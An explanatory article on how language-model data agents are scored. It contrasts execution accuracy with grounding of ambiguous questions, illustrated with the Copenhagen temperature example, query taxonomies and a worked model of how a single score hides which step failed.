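# Separating execution accuracy from cooperative grounding in evaluations of language-model data agents

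## How data agents answer questions and how the answers are scored

A data agent is a language-model system that answers questions about tables, files or databases by writing and running code. A user types a question in ordinary language, such as how many orders a shop shipped in March, and the agent replies with a number, a table or a chart. The agent must first work out what the question means in terms of the data, and then compute the answer. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference answers, and most benchmarks combine both steps in a single score.

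The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses "data agent" only for systems that work in several steps, where each action can depend on what the previous one returned. Many benchmarks also allow simpler systems that write one query and stop, and score them the same way.

### Three forms of data agent

In text-to-SQL, the agent turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and the user knows which database the question concerns. *Spider* (2018) is a text-to-SQL benchmark with 10,181 questions over 200 databases. One easy question asks how many cars have more than 4 cylinders, and the reference query counts the rows of a car table in which the cylinder column exceeds 4. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced a harder benchmark, BIRD, whose databases average 549,000 rows, compared with about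 2,000 in Spider. Many BIRD questions include a written hint explaining a formula or a code in the data. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025) uses company-scale databases, often with more than 1,000 columns, and an answer can take over 100 lines of SQL.

In question answering over tables, the agent usually receives a single table, often from Wikipedia, and returns a value or a sentence. In the open-domain version, the user does not know which tables exist, and the agent must first find the right one. The wording of the question then matters more, because no agreed database narrows down what the user could mean.

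In the remaining form, analysis over files, the agent writes programs, typically in Python, that load spreadsheets or other data files and may fit a regression or draw a chart. DA-Code, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, accepts charts and tables as well as text as answers. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, compared 15 datasets across all three forms and noted that most of them accept only one "gold" interpretation.

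### From a question to a number

Gomm and colleagues use the question "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" to show how much a short request leaves open. "Average" could mean the mean or the median. Someone also has to decide which months count as summer, which years to include, and, if the data come from more than one weather station, which station to use. Settling these choices produces what they call an actionable interpretation, which is one specific procedure together with the exact data it applies to.

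Suppose the agent has a small file of monthly mean temperatures in °C (the figures are invented):

| Station | Year | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 2024 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| City | 2025 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 13 |
| Airport | 2024 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| Airport | 2025 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 13 |

Even this file supports 36 readings of the question: June to August or July to September, either year or both, either station or both, mean or median. The answers run from 15.7 to 19.0. Let the benchmark's reading be the mean over June, July and August of both years at the city station. An agent that settles on the same reading can move on to execution, which covers everything it does to compute the answer once the interpretation is fixed. If the file has one row for each station, year and month, the query could look like this:

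```sql
SELECT AVG(temperature)
FROM monthly_means
WHERE station = 'City'
  AND year IN (2024, 2025)
  AND month IN (6, 7, 8)
```

The database averages six values (16, 18, 18, 17, 20 and 19) and returns 18.0, which the agent reports.

Something can go differently at each step, and with these figures the outcome is the same every time:

- **Interpretation.** The agent takes summer in the astronomical sense, from the June solstice to the September equinox. With only monthly data to hand, it settles on July, August and September. Its code is faultless and returns 17.0.
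- **Code.** The agent means June to August, as the benchmark does, but the file numbers its months from 0, so that June is month 5. The query above then picks up July, August and September and returns 17.0.
- **Number.** The agent chooses the right months and writes a query that lists both stations. The database returns 18.0 for the city and 17.0 for the airport, and the agent copies the airport figure into its reply.

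All of these cases are what Zhou and colleagues call a silent failure, in which the agent finishes without an explicit error but its output is wrong or incomplete in meaning. Someone who sees only the figure 17.0 cannot tell which case occurred, and each needs a different remedy. The agent that misread the month column should have looked at a few rows before filtering, and the one that copied the wrong line should have checked its reply against its own output. The agent that used the astronomical summer may not have made a mistake, since a user who thinks of summer as ending at the equinox would accept 17.0 as correct. But it should have asked what the user meant by summer, or at least noted the months it used.

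### Execution accuracy

The usual metric is execution accuracy. A benchmark has *N* questions, each with a gold answer, which in text-to-SQL is the result of running a reference query. Write $V_n$ for the gold result on question *n* and $\hat{V}_n$ for the result of the agent's query. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* defines the metric for BIRD as

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n), \qquad \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_n = \hat{V}_n \\ 0 & \text{if } V_n \neq \hat{V}_n \end{cases}$$

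Each question is scored 1 if the two results are identical and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the average. Table and file benchmarks that require an exact value apply much the same rule to that value. The Copenhagen answer of 17.0 scores 0 however the agent reached it.

The "execution" in execution accuracy refers to running the two queries to compare their results. The metric does not isolate an agent's skill at execution. It is attractive because it ignores the style of a query. An older metric, exact set match, compares queries clause by clause, so it can mark down a correct query written in an unusual form. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes execution accuracy as the dominant approach on Spider, BIRD and WikiSQL, an earlier single-table benchmark.

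However, queries that mean different things can return the same result. The mean and median of the six city values above are both 18.0, so an agent that computed the median when the benchmark called for the mean would be marked correct. *Spider* noted this problem in 2018, with the example of two unrelated queries that both return an empty value. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) points out that two queries are strictly equivalent only if they agree on every possible database. A benchmark can test only a few. The same paper notes that sound answers can also be marked wrong, because a question in ordinary language may have several readings while a reference query tends to cover only one.

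*Spider* tries to exclude ambiguous questions. Its annotators asked for the class with the largest number of students rather than "What is the most popular class at University X?", because "popular" could refer to a class's rating or its enrolment. *Spider* acknowledges that real users do ask ambiguous questions, and leaves them to future systems that can hold a conversation. When questions have been vetted in this way, a mismatch with the gold result is fair evidence that the system got something wrong. That evidence is weaker when a benchmark includes ambiguous questions.

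### Grounding between user and system

In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the joint process by which people establish that they have understood one another. Both parties must believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of understanding. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she then answers no. On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until this clarification was complete.

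One common form of evidence of understanding is a fitting next turn, such as an answer that suits the question. This evidence can mislead users of data agents. A temperature is a fitting reply to a question about temperature, so a user will take "17.0 °C" as a sign that the agent has understood, whichever months the agent used to calculate it.

*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Grice (1975), is the standard reference on why users leave so much out. Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. Under this principle, the maxim of quantity requires speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. For example, if someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, "rather than two or six". Grice had doubts about the second requirement,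 since too much information may only waste time. Still, the maxim makes sense of the short Copenhagen question, because a user who expects the listener to know what summer is has no reason to list the months.

Grice's maxims seem to ask speakers to get each utterance right at the first attempt. Clark and Brennan object that speakers often cannot, because they are short of time, make slips, or know too little about the person they are addressing. They prefer the principle of least collaborative effort from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a study of how pairs of people agree on what a phrase refers to. According to this principle, people try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A rough phrase that the partner helps to finish can take the pair less work than a perfect sentence. For example, someone who has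 never opened the temperature file cannot name a station in it, and one question back from the agent may take less effort than a specification that tries to foresee every column.

Gomm and colleagues adopt both ideas and treat an underspecified question as a division of labour, in which the user states some details and leaves the system to supply others. Their version of grounding requires less than Clark and Brennan's, because an agent can settle a detail by convention or by a reasonable choice, without any sign from the user that the choice was right. They still recommend that systems disclose such choices so that users can step in. A benchmark that allows only one question and one answer has no acceptance phase.

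AI researchers also use "grounded" in another sense, to describe an answer whose claims are supported by retrieved documents or data. Zhou and colleagues use the word this way when they discuss whether an agent's evidence is grounded in the underlying documents. An answer can easily be grounded in one sense but not the other. The file fully supports every version of the 17.0 answer, since each value behind it can be checked there, but the user and agent may still have meant different things by "summer" or had different stations in mind.

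### What agents could do in late 2026

Scores on the established text-to-SQL benchmarks have risen very fast. When Spider 2.0 was new, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview model solved 17.0% of its tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) report in *Argo-Bench* that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a 547-question version, had reached 96.7% by late September 2026. The top BIRD entry stood at 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for people who had the benchmark's hints and 72.4% for people who didn't. All these scores depend on the quality of the answer keys, and Jin, Choi and colleagues found annotation error rates above 50% in both BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow.

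Harder tasks leave much more room for improvement. Argo-Bench, from the company TextQL, has 210 tasks set in the 235-table data warehouse of a simulated food-delivery business. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them. Many of the failing runs used sound methods on the wrong record, objective or quantity. One task depended on which customers were members when the company sent them a discount offer. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing runs determined membership from the contract dates. Seven of those did the computation competently, getting every other figure right to within a few dollars, but used the wrong definition of "member" for that company's data.

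Tomitsuka and colleagues could see this because they examined individual runs, which an accuracy figure does not describe. BIRD's top entry scored 82.4%, so it returned something other than the gold result on 17.6% of the questions. Some of those misses may be faulty joins. Others may be defensible readings that the annotator did not choose, or attempts at questions with too little information for anyone to answer. All of these lower the score equally, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the agent needs to get better at working out what the user meant or at computing the answer.

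## Sorting queries by who must supply the missing detail

A developer has to know how open a question was to different readings before they can tell a misreading from a miscalculation. Gomm and colleagues sort queries by whether the user, a shared convention or the system has to supply each detail the answer depends on. They present these categories as definitions, but someone labelling a benchmark could follow them as a procedure.

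### From details to query types

The labeller starts by listing everything an analyst would have to know before computing an answer. For each detail, the labeller works through these questions and stops at the first yes:

1. Does the user supply it? The user may name it outright ("Apple Inc.") or rely on context to complete it, as with "past 20 years" when the system knows the current year. This is user-provided grounding.
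2. Does a near-universal convention settle it? Someone who asks for the highest mountain means the highest in the world. This is conventional grounding.
3. Can the system reasonably choose? A user who asks about the "relationship between" two quantities leaves the system to pick a measure, such as Pearson correlation (how closely the points follow a straight line) or Spearman correlation (how closely the two rankings agree). This is selective grounding.

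A detail is irresolvable if neither the user, convention, nor the system can settle it. One such detail makes the whole query uncooperative, however precise the rest is. All other queries are cooperative. A cooperative query is unambiguous if the user and convention together settle every detail, and ambiguous if the system has to choose at least one. Unambiguous queries are therefore a subset of cooperative queries, but Gomm and colleagues sometimes list "unambiguous, cooperative, and uncooperative queries", using "cooperative" to mean only the ambiguous cooperative ones.

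If the choices do not constrain one another, the number of actionable interpretations of a cooperative query *q* is the product of the number of reasonable options for each of its *m* details:

$$|I(q)| = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_m$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 for any detail that the user or a convention settles, so an unambiguous query has exactly one interpretation. The small temperature file allowed 36 interpretations of the Copenhagen question, the product 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 for summer, years, station and kind of average. If the system takes summer as June to August, 18 interpretations remain. Using both years leaves 6, picking the city station leaves 2, and picking the mean leaves 1. The count means little for an uncooperative query, because at least one detail has no set of options from which the system could justify a choice.

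*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) extends the framework, using the question "What is the average income in Paris?" as an example. By convention, "Paris" means the capital of France, not one of the American towns of that name. The boundary of Paris is a choice, since the city proper, the greater metropolitan area and the Île-de-France region are all defensible. If the question omitted "in Paris", neither a convention nor a principled list of options would supply a place, and the system would have to ask. Under the extended framework, a system may apply a convention without comment but must disclose a choice, because the user could otherwise mistake one analytical decision for an objective fact.

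### What a query can leave open

Gomm and colleagues divide the details into a procedural side (what to compute) and a data side (what to compute it on). Each side has several dimensions:

| Side | Dimension | Example that states it | Example that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Intent | "calculate the average" | "tell me about" |
| Procedure | Method | "top 5 by revenue" | "best", with no measure |
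| Data | Core entity | "hospitals" | "the recent race" |
| Data | Time bounds | "2024 Olympics" | "What was the stock price of Apple?" |
| Data | Domain bounds | "California hospitals" | "highest-paid employees", with no company |
| Data | Structure by time | "by year" | "How has revenue developed?" (monthly or yearly figures) |
| Data | Structure by domain | "per department" | "How does rent vary across Europe?" (by country or by city) |

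The table includes the last two rows because a place or a date can either limit which hospitals count, as in "California hospitals in 2024", or determine how the comparison is divided, as in "compare hospitals by state over years".

Some details that a query leaves out can be filled in by convention. In the labelling instructions for their audit of 15 datasets, Gomm and colleagues treat a present-tense question about a country's population as a request for the latest figure. The same question in the past tense, with no date, has no safe default.

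These dimensions leave out the form of the answer. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* adds it as an "output need", which users often leave entirely to the system. A benchmark that compares results exactly can then mark the system wrong for a detail the user never specified. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) sorts 44 cases of ambiguous questions, and in 20 of them the wording leaves the exact output open. When one question asks for a recorded lap time, for example, the reference query returns it in milliseconds and the model's query returns it as a readable time. In another nine cases, it is unclear which column or value a phrase refers to, such as "Fresno schools" in a database that records both the city and the county of Fresno.

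### Easy and hard cases

The table below applies the procedure to five queries, some in more than one setting. "Open web" means the system must find its own data and the user has no particular table in mind.

| Query | Asked of | What decides the type | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the highest mountain? | Open web | Convention supplies "in the world" and height above sea level | Unambiguous |
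| What is the average temperature? | Open web | No place, and no short list of likely ones | Uncooperative |
| What is the average temperature? | The Copenhagen file | The place is clear, but months, years, station and kind of average are open | Ambiguous cooperative |
| What is the relationship between school spending and literacy across countries? | Open web | The measure of the relationship | Ambiguous cooperative |
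| Who is the best player? | Open web | No sport, league or measure | Uncooperative |
| Who is the best player? | One football league's season statistics | Goals, assists or some other measure | Ambiguous cooperative |
| Who is the best player? | A chess club's rating list | By convention, the highest rating | Unambiguous |
| Who are the highest-paid employees? | Open web | No company | Uncooperative |
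| Who are the highest-paid employees? | One company's payroll database | How many to list, and whether pay includes bonuses | Ambiguous cooperative |

The relationship query is harder to classify than the table suggests. In the main text, Gomm and colleagues use "relationship between" as their example of a choice that the user delegates to the system, but their labelling instructions list the same phrase as a vague intent, alongside "tell me about". The query is ambiguous under both labels, so the inconsistency does not affect their count of unambiguous queries, but it does affect how a system should respond. The system should pick a measure and name it if only the measure is open, but ask the user if the goal itself is unclear.

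The user's goal may well be unclear here. Pearson and Spearman correlation both describe how two quantities vary together. But someone deciding a school budget may want to know whether more spending would raise literacy, and no correlation measure would answer that. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* puts such causal questions in a separate tier from descriptive ones, because answering them takes assumptions about what causes what. "Ambiguous cooperative" is a fair label as long as the user wants a description of the data, but a labeller can only guess from the wording whether they do.

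### Why the setting matters

Three of the queries in the table change type when the setting changes, even with the same wording. Gomm and colleagues explain this through the user's mental model, the picture the user has of the system and its data. An employee using the company's own payroll tool has no reason to name the company in a question. On the open web, the same question relies on knowledge the system does not have. A label such as "uncooperative" therefore depends on both the query and its setting, so a benchmark that moves questions from one setting to another can change their types.

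A user's assumptions may also differ from what the data contain. Someone who asks for Fresno schools may not know that Fresno is both a city and a county, and so would not see a need to specify which. Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2026), in *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering*, give similar examples from a table of six people and their points. "How many A points does John have?" sounds complete, but the table has two Johns, one with 4 points and one with 1. A request for the three people with the most A points also sounds complete, but three people tie for third place.

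A labeller would call the request for the top three unambiguous from its wording alone, but not after seeing the table. The data can also remove an ambiguity, as they would for the Fresno question if the database had no county column. A system that asks all its clarifying questions before it opens any table will miss ambiguities that appear only in the data.

### What users cannot yet specify

Gomm and colleagues suggest that users may write uncooperative queries because they mistakenly believe the system has enough information. Older work on library search offers another explanation. In 1980 the information scientist Nicholas Belkin proposed that a search for information begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge". In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) describe a person who recognises that they don't know enough to deal with a problem but generally can't specify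 what would fill the gap. The person would already need much of the missing knowledge to describe it precisely.

Belkin and colleagues concluded from this that searching for the document most similar to the request, as systems of the time did, makes sense only if the request describes the ideal answer. In their design study, they judged that this kind of matching would suit only two of 35 people. That judgement was intuitive and concerned documents, so the proportion is weak evidence about data agents. But their reasoning applies at least as well to tables, because a person who has never seen a dataset doesn't know its columns or its flaws.

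*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* has an example of such a flaw. A public-health officer preparing a traffic policy asks for the average nitrogen dioxide level in each borough of a city. The request is clear, but the averages reflect where the city put its sensors, which may not be where people breathe the most polluted air. The officer cannot ask for a correction without knowing about this problem. A correct answer to an unambiguous query may therefore not help the person who asked, because the query's type describes how well its words pin down an interpretation, not whether they match the need.

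Belkin's point also limits what a clarifying question can do. Gomm and colleagues (2026) distinguish users who can supply a missing detail when asked from users who cannot because they do not know what data or methods the system has. A user who asks "What is the average income?" can usually name a place, but the second group must first be shown what is available. For example, "Which station?" is a poor question for someone who has never opened the temperature file. It is better to tell them that the file covers a city station and an airport station, and then ask which to use. Belkin and colleagues likewise wanted systems to work through repeated exchanges, since people's needs change as they learn.

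### Other ways of classing ambiguity

Most other classifications record where an ambiguity comes from. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, a text-to-SQL benchmark, sort ambiguous questions by linguistic form:

- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for every gym or for the activities that all the gyms have in common.
- **Attachment.** In a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire" contract, the condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
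- **Vagueness.** A question about a banking institution may refer to the bank, to a branch or to both.

They define ambiguity by counting. Let *f(s)* be the set of SQL queries that a question *s* can mean on a known database, where two queries count as different only if their results differ. The question is ambiguous if

$$|f(s)| \geq 2$$

Whether a query is ambiguous also depends on the database. The gym question has two readings only because several gyms offer the same class, yoga. Saparina and Lapata generated 846 databases so that such questions would remain ambiguous given the data. They leave out uncertainty about the output format.

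*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala et al., 2026) uses a similar count and adds that a question is unanswerable if the set is empty. Its eight categories describe root causes, some of which arise when a system receives written background knowledge along with the database. For example, two documents may define student performance differently, so the system has two conventions to follow.

The number of valid readings a query has does not determine who may choose between them. "What are my courses?" has one valid reading for every student who might be asking, so Sullutrone and colleagues class it as ambiguous. Under the framework of Gomm and colleagues, the login would supply the missing detail as part of the context. Without a login, the query is uncooperative, because the system cannot reasonably guess which student is asking. A query can also be unanswerable without being uncooperative. *ABISS* classes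 "List the administrative staff in the engineering department" as unanswerable because the university's database has no staff records, but the query itself is clear, and *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* treats missing data as a separate problem from missing specification.

A count of ambiguous questions can also include some with readings that few people would have in mind. When two experts checked a sample of the questions in *ABISS*, they found both readings natural in 84.3% of the ambiguous cases. The rest technically had two readings, but a person might well have seen only one.

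*PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers data preparation, where users give long instructions for cleaning and combining tables. It distinguishes ambiguities about the data (does "sales" mean the amount or the number of sales?), about concepts (what makes a customer "high-value"?) and about operations (what should happen in cases the instructions do not properly cover?). Operations account for 48.5% of the ambiguities in the benchmark and data for 16.8%, which leaves just over a third for concepts.

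Their example of an operational ambiguity is a shop that charges $5 to ship fragile items and $3 to ship orders of "$100+". The rules leave three gaps:

- An order of exactly $100 may or may not qualify for the $3 rate. By the framework of Gomm and colleagues, convention probably settles this, since most readers take "$100+" to include $100.
- A fragile order worth $120 meets both rules, and could cost $5, $3 or $8.
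- An ordinary order worth $40 meets neither rule.

In the last two cases, the fee depends on the shop's policy, which the system cannot reasonably choose. If the data contain such orders, the system has to ask the user. One class in *PrepBench* therefore includes both a detail that the system can fill in and details that only the user can supply.

Some classifications tie the ambiguity more closely to the table. Osés Grijalba and colleagues' categories include uncertainty over rows, columns, ties and units. *ARCS* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving each ambiguity a linguistic source, such as a word with several meanings, and a location in the database, such as the set of columns the word might refer to. Categories like these help a developer find ambiguities because they describe what to look for. Gomm and colleagues' framework is more useful for deciding what the agent should do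 next, and a benchmark could record both kinds of category.

### Objections to the framework

Conventions vary between fields and cultures, so labellers may disagree about whether a query is ambiguous. In a request for "sales this week", the week starts on Sunday for many Americans and on Monday for most Europeans. Papers also differ on "average". Gomm and colleagues count the choice between mean and median as open in the Copenhagen question, but their labelling instructions accept a plain unweighted average as a common-sense default. Xu and colleagues list "average price" as ambiguous because it could mean a simple or a weighted average. When Gomm and colleagues had annotators label queries independently, the disagreements often came from differences in the annotators' knowledge of a field. They switched to having one expert correct labels produced by a language model, which makes the labels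 consistent but reliant on one person's sense of what is conventional.

The best answer to the objection is to tie each convention to a setting instead of looking for universal ones. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* allows for "domain defaults" and suggests that systems could also use a person's role and earlier requests to interpret new ones. A payroll tool in Chicago can start the week on Sunday, and a user who sees the dates in the output can correct it. This largely meets the objection for systems in use, provided that they disclose any convention their users might not share. The objection is harder to meet for benchmarks, because each query has one label, fixed in advance for everyone. Benchmark builders would have to state whose conventions they assume and treat a query as ambiguous when informed people in that group disagree.

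The border between a choice and an irresolvable gap is also uncertain. The labelling instructions allow a system to assume the widest sensible domain, so that "largest economy" means the largest in the world. By that rule, "What is the average temperature?" could mean the average for the whole Earth, and a climate scientist might well read it that way. Gomm and colleagues reply that no strong convention or well-defined set of options supplies the place. But a well-defined set is not enough to make the gap a choice, since a university could easily list every student who might be asking for "my courses". A more useful test is whether the user could accept any of the options once the system had said which one it used. Someone who asks about a relationship can often accept either correlation measure, but a student who asks for "my courses" will not accept another student's.

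Gomm and colleagues write that users "deliberately leave choices underspecified" to give the system some freedom. Some surely do, but others forget a detail or, as Belkin argued, do not know that it exists, and all of them may type the same words. Gomm and colleagues analysed benchmark questions and did not observe users, so they cannot tell from their evidence how common deliberate delegation is.

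The framework does not need that claim about motive. A labeller can judge whether reasonable options exist from the words and the setting alone, and the 2026 paper makes the more cautious claim that a system can interpret an omission as delegation. If the system discloses its choice, users who meant to delegate can ignore the note, and users who forgot a detail can correct the choice. This works only if users understand the note, and "I used Spearman correlation" will not help someone who has never heard of it. The choice is easier to judge if the note also gives its effect, for example that the average is 18.0 °C for June to August and would be 17.0 °C for July to September.

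## Why a single accuracy score cannot show which step failed

Gomm and colleagues argue that a benchmark with mixed query types conflates the ability to execute an analysis correctly with the ability to choose an interpretation as people would. Their argument is verbal, so the simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two are conflated and how much that can hide. The model is not a published result.

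### One score, several unknowns

For each query type *t* (unambiguous, ambiguous cooperative or uncooperative), let

- $w_t$ be the share of the benchmark's questions that are of this type,
- $a_t$ be the chance that the agent picks the gold interpretation, meaning the reading behind the gold answer, and
- $e_t$ be the chance that the agent executes correctly once it has picked that interpretation.

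Ignoring lucky matches, the agent earns the mark only if it does both. On a question of type *t* the chance of that is $a_t e_t$, so the expected score is

$$S = \sum_t w_t \, a_t \, e_t$$

$e_t$ covers only cases where the agent already has the gold interpretation, so the product $a_t e_t$ does not assume that the two steps are independent. If an agent that fails at either step still returns the gold result by luck with probability $l_t$, then $a_t e_t$ becomes $a_t e_t + (1 - a_t e_t)\,l_t$.

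A leaderboard gives only *S*. Even if someone has labelled every question, so that the shares are known, that leaves one equation with six unknowns. Some strong assumptions cut the number down. Suppose the agent always picks the gold interpretation of an unambiguous query, guesses it for one uncooperative query in ten, and executes equally well on all types. Take a mix of 30% unambiguous, 50% ambiguous cooperative and 20% uncooperative queries, and write *a* for the agent's chance on the ambiguous ones. Then

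$$S = e\,(0.30 \times 1 + 0.50\,a + 0.20 \times 0.1) = e\,(0.32 + 0.50\,a)$$

A score of 51.3% fits an agent that never makes an execution error but picks the gold reading of only 39% of the ambiguous queries. It also fits an agent that always picks the gold reading but executes correctly only 63% of the time, and a range of combinations in between. More questions of the same kinds would help estimate *S* more precisely but would not separate *a* from *e*.

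### Two systems with the same score

System A executes well (*e* = 0.90) but picks the gold reading of only half the ambiguous queries (*a* = 0.50). System B makes more execution errors (*e* = 0.70) but picks the gold reading far more often (*a* = 0.83). Their scores are

$$S_A = 0.90 \times (0.32 + 0.50 \times 0.50) = 0.513$$

$$S_B = 0.70 \times (0.32 + 0.50 \times 0.83) = 0.5145$$

Anyone comparing the two on this benchmark would call them equal. With a different mix of questions, one of them pulls ahead:

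| Unambiguous / ambiguous / uncooperative | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 51% | 51% |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 73% | 61% |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 46% | 54% |

Both systems are the same in every row. A scores 90% on unambiguous queries and 45% on ambiguous ones, while B scores 70% and 58%, so their ranking depends on how many queries of each type the benchmark's builders happened to collect.

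In this example, separate scores for ambiguous and unambiguous queries would show which step failed. On unambiguous queries *a* is 1, so the score is *e*. Dividing the score on ambiguous queries by *e* gives *a*, which is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50 for A and 0.581 / 0.70 = 0.83 for B. This works only if execution is equally reliable on both types, which may well be false for real benchmarks. Gomm and colleagues point out that more complex analyses take more work to specify, so the ambiguous queries in a benchmark may also be harder to compute.

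Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of published systems. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored 19 text-to-SQL methods on 500 BIRD questions, once by execution accuracy and once by whether the query answered the question. For the second score, a language model first judges each query without seeing the reference. If the verdict is favourable, a further pass uses the reference to challenge it. CSC-SQL-32B, a system fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 by 71.5% to 55.7% on execution accuracy, but GPT-5 led by 88.9% to 78.3% on the second score.

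The judge is a model, but it agreed with human experts much more closely than execution accuracy did. On 585 answers, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 for the judge and 0.26 for execution accuracy. Pei and colleagues kept only answers on which two experts agreed, so the comparison leaves out the most contestable cases. The reversal is also not a clean measurement of *a*, because faulty reference queries accounted for roughly 45% of the disagreements they examined between the two scores, and ambiguous questions for only about 10%.

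### False penalties and false credits

The formula assumes that every answer was marked correctly. But an agent can lose the mark for an answer that a user would have accepted (a false penalty) or gain it for an answer that did not deserve it (a false credit). *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) names unanswerable and ambiguous queries as the main causes of noise in evaluation data.

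The commonest false penalty for ambiguous queries is a zero for a defensible reading. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, use a request for "the average rental price per day" of a set of films. Two films are enough to show the problem:

| Film | Rental price | Rental length | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6 | 2 days | $3 |
| Second | $6 | 6 days | $1 |

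An agent can average the two daily prices and get $2.00. It can also divide the average price of $6 by the average length of 4 days and get $1.50, which gives the longer rental more weight. Both methods are sensible. If the reference query uses the second, an agent that reports $2.00 scores zero, the same as an agent that adds up the wrong column.

Such choices also matter outside benchmarks. Xu, Lin and Ma recall an influential study of public debt that first worked out each country's average growth and then took the mean of those averages. A single high-debt year in one country therefore carried the same weight as a long run of them in another. The study estimated average growth in high-debt countries at -0.1% a year. Other economists corrected the data, counted each year equally, and got 2.2%.

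Xu, Lin and Ma tested how often benchmarks penalise a defensible reading by giving four models 79 BIRD questions on which a second valid reading changes the answer. By BIRD's key, 236 of the 316 answers were wrong, but 99 of those, about two in five, were exactly right under the other reading. The remaining 137 matched neither. Accepting either reading raised accuracy from 25% to 57%. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) reports a more even split in a system that turns questions into plans for computing over an agent's stored memory. Of 51 answers that failed because of how the system interpreted the question when planning, it had misread a clear question in 25 and chosen a defensible reading that differed from the reference's in 26.

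Unspecified details of the output, such as the order of the columns, cause false penalties too, as *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) notes.

Two readings can also give the same result on the test data, as the mean and median of the Copenhagen temperatures did. The agent may deserve its mark, but the mark doesn't show which reading it chose, and anyone who takes it as evidence of agreement with the annotator will overestimate *a*. This is common. When Xu, Lin and Ma ran the alternative reading of 664 BIRD questions that leave a calculation choice open, the answer stayed the same on 508.

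*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches systematically for such coincidences. Given a query that passed and the reference query, it looks for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two return different results. One BIRD question asks how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. Counting examinations and counting distinct patients both give 2 on BIRD's data, but the counts would differ on a database containing just one such patient with two examinations.

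An agent can also get an undeserved mark this way. In the Copenhagen example, where the gold answer was 18.0, an agent that took "average summer temperature" to mean the city station's figure for July 2024 alone would also be marked correct, even though one month of one year is not an average summer. *Taming SQL Complexity* points out that such coincidences are more likely when there is little data.

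Among the 32-billion-parameter version of CSC-SQL's answers to 1,533 questions, Klopfenstein and colleagues found 207 queries that passed but were not equivalent to the reference query. They checked 50 of these by hand. The agent's query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%, while in most of the others the reference query was wrong. If that sample is typical, about 54 of the system's wrong queries were marked correct, which raised its score by 3.5 percentage points. That is a modest increase, but enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

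Faulty code can also pass by luck. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and had to change the data for six of them so that wrong queries would stop passing. One question was which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and a query that sorts them as text puts "11:00" before "2:00". This gives a wrong answer only if a lap takes more than ten minutes, so they added an eleven-minute lap. They also found that one system had gained two marks by making the same mistake as the annotator, counting repeated entries more than once, and it lost those marks after the correction.

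An accuracy score can reward an agent for guessing what an uncooperative query leaves out. Suppose a benchmark asks "What is the average temperature?" without naming a place or file, and the annotator had Copenhagen in mind. An agent that guesses Copenhagen and replies "18.0 °C" is marked correct, while one that asks "Where?" gets no credit, although asking is the better response. In the example above, system A gets 1.8 percentage points from uncooperative queries and would lose all of them by asking. Li, Gong and colleagues use "ungrounded success" for a related case, in which an agent gets a correct result without addressing all of the query's ambiguities.

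Such guesses can be informed, since a system that has seen other questions by the same annotators may have learned their habits. Jin and colleagues found seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that an agent can pass only by removing quotation marks from the results. None of the questions mentions this requirement, so even a careful reader cannot discover it.

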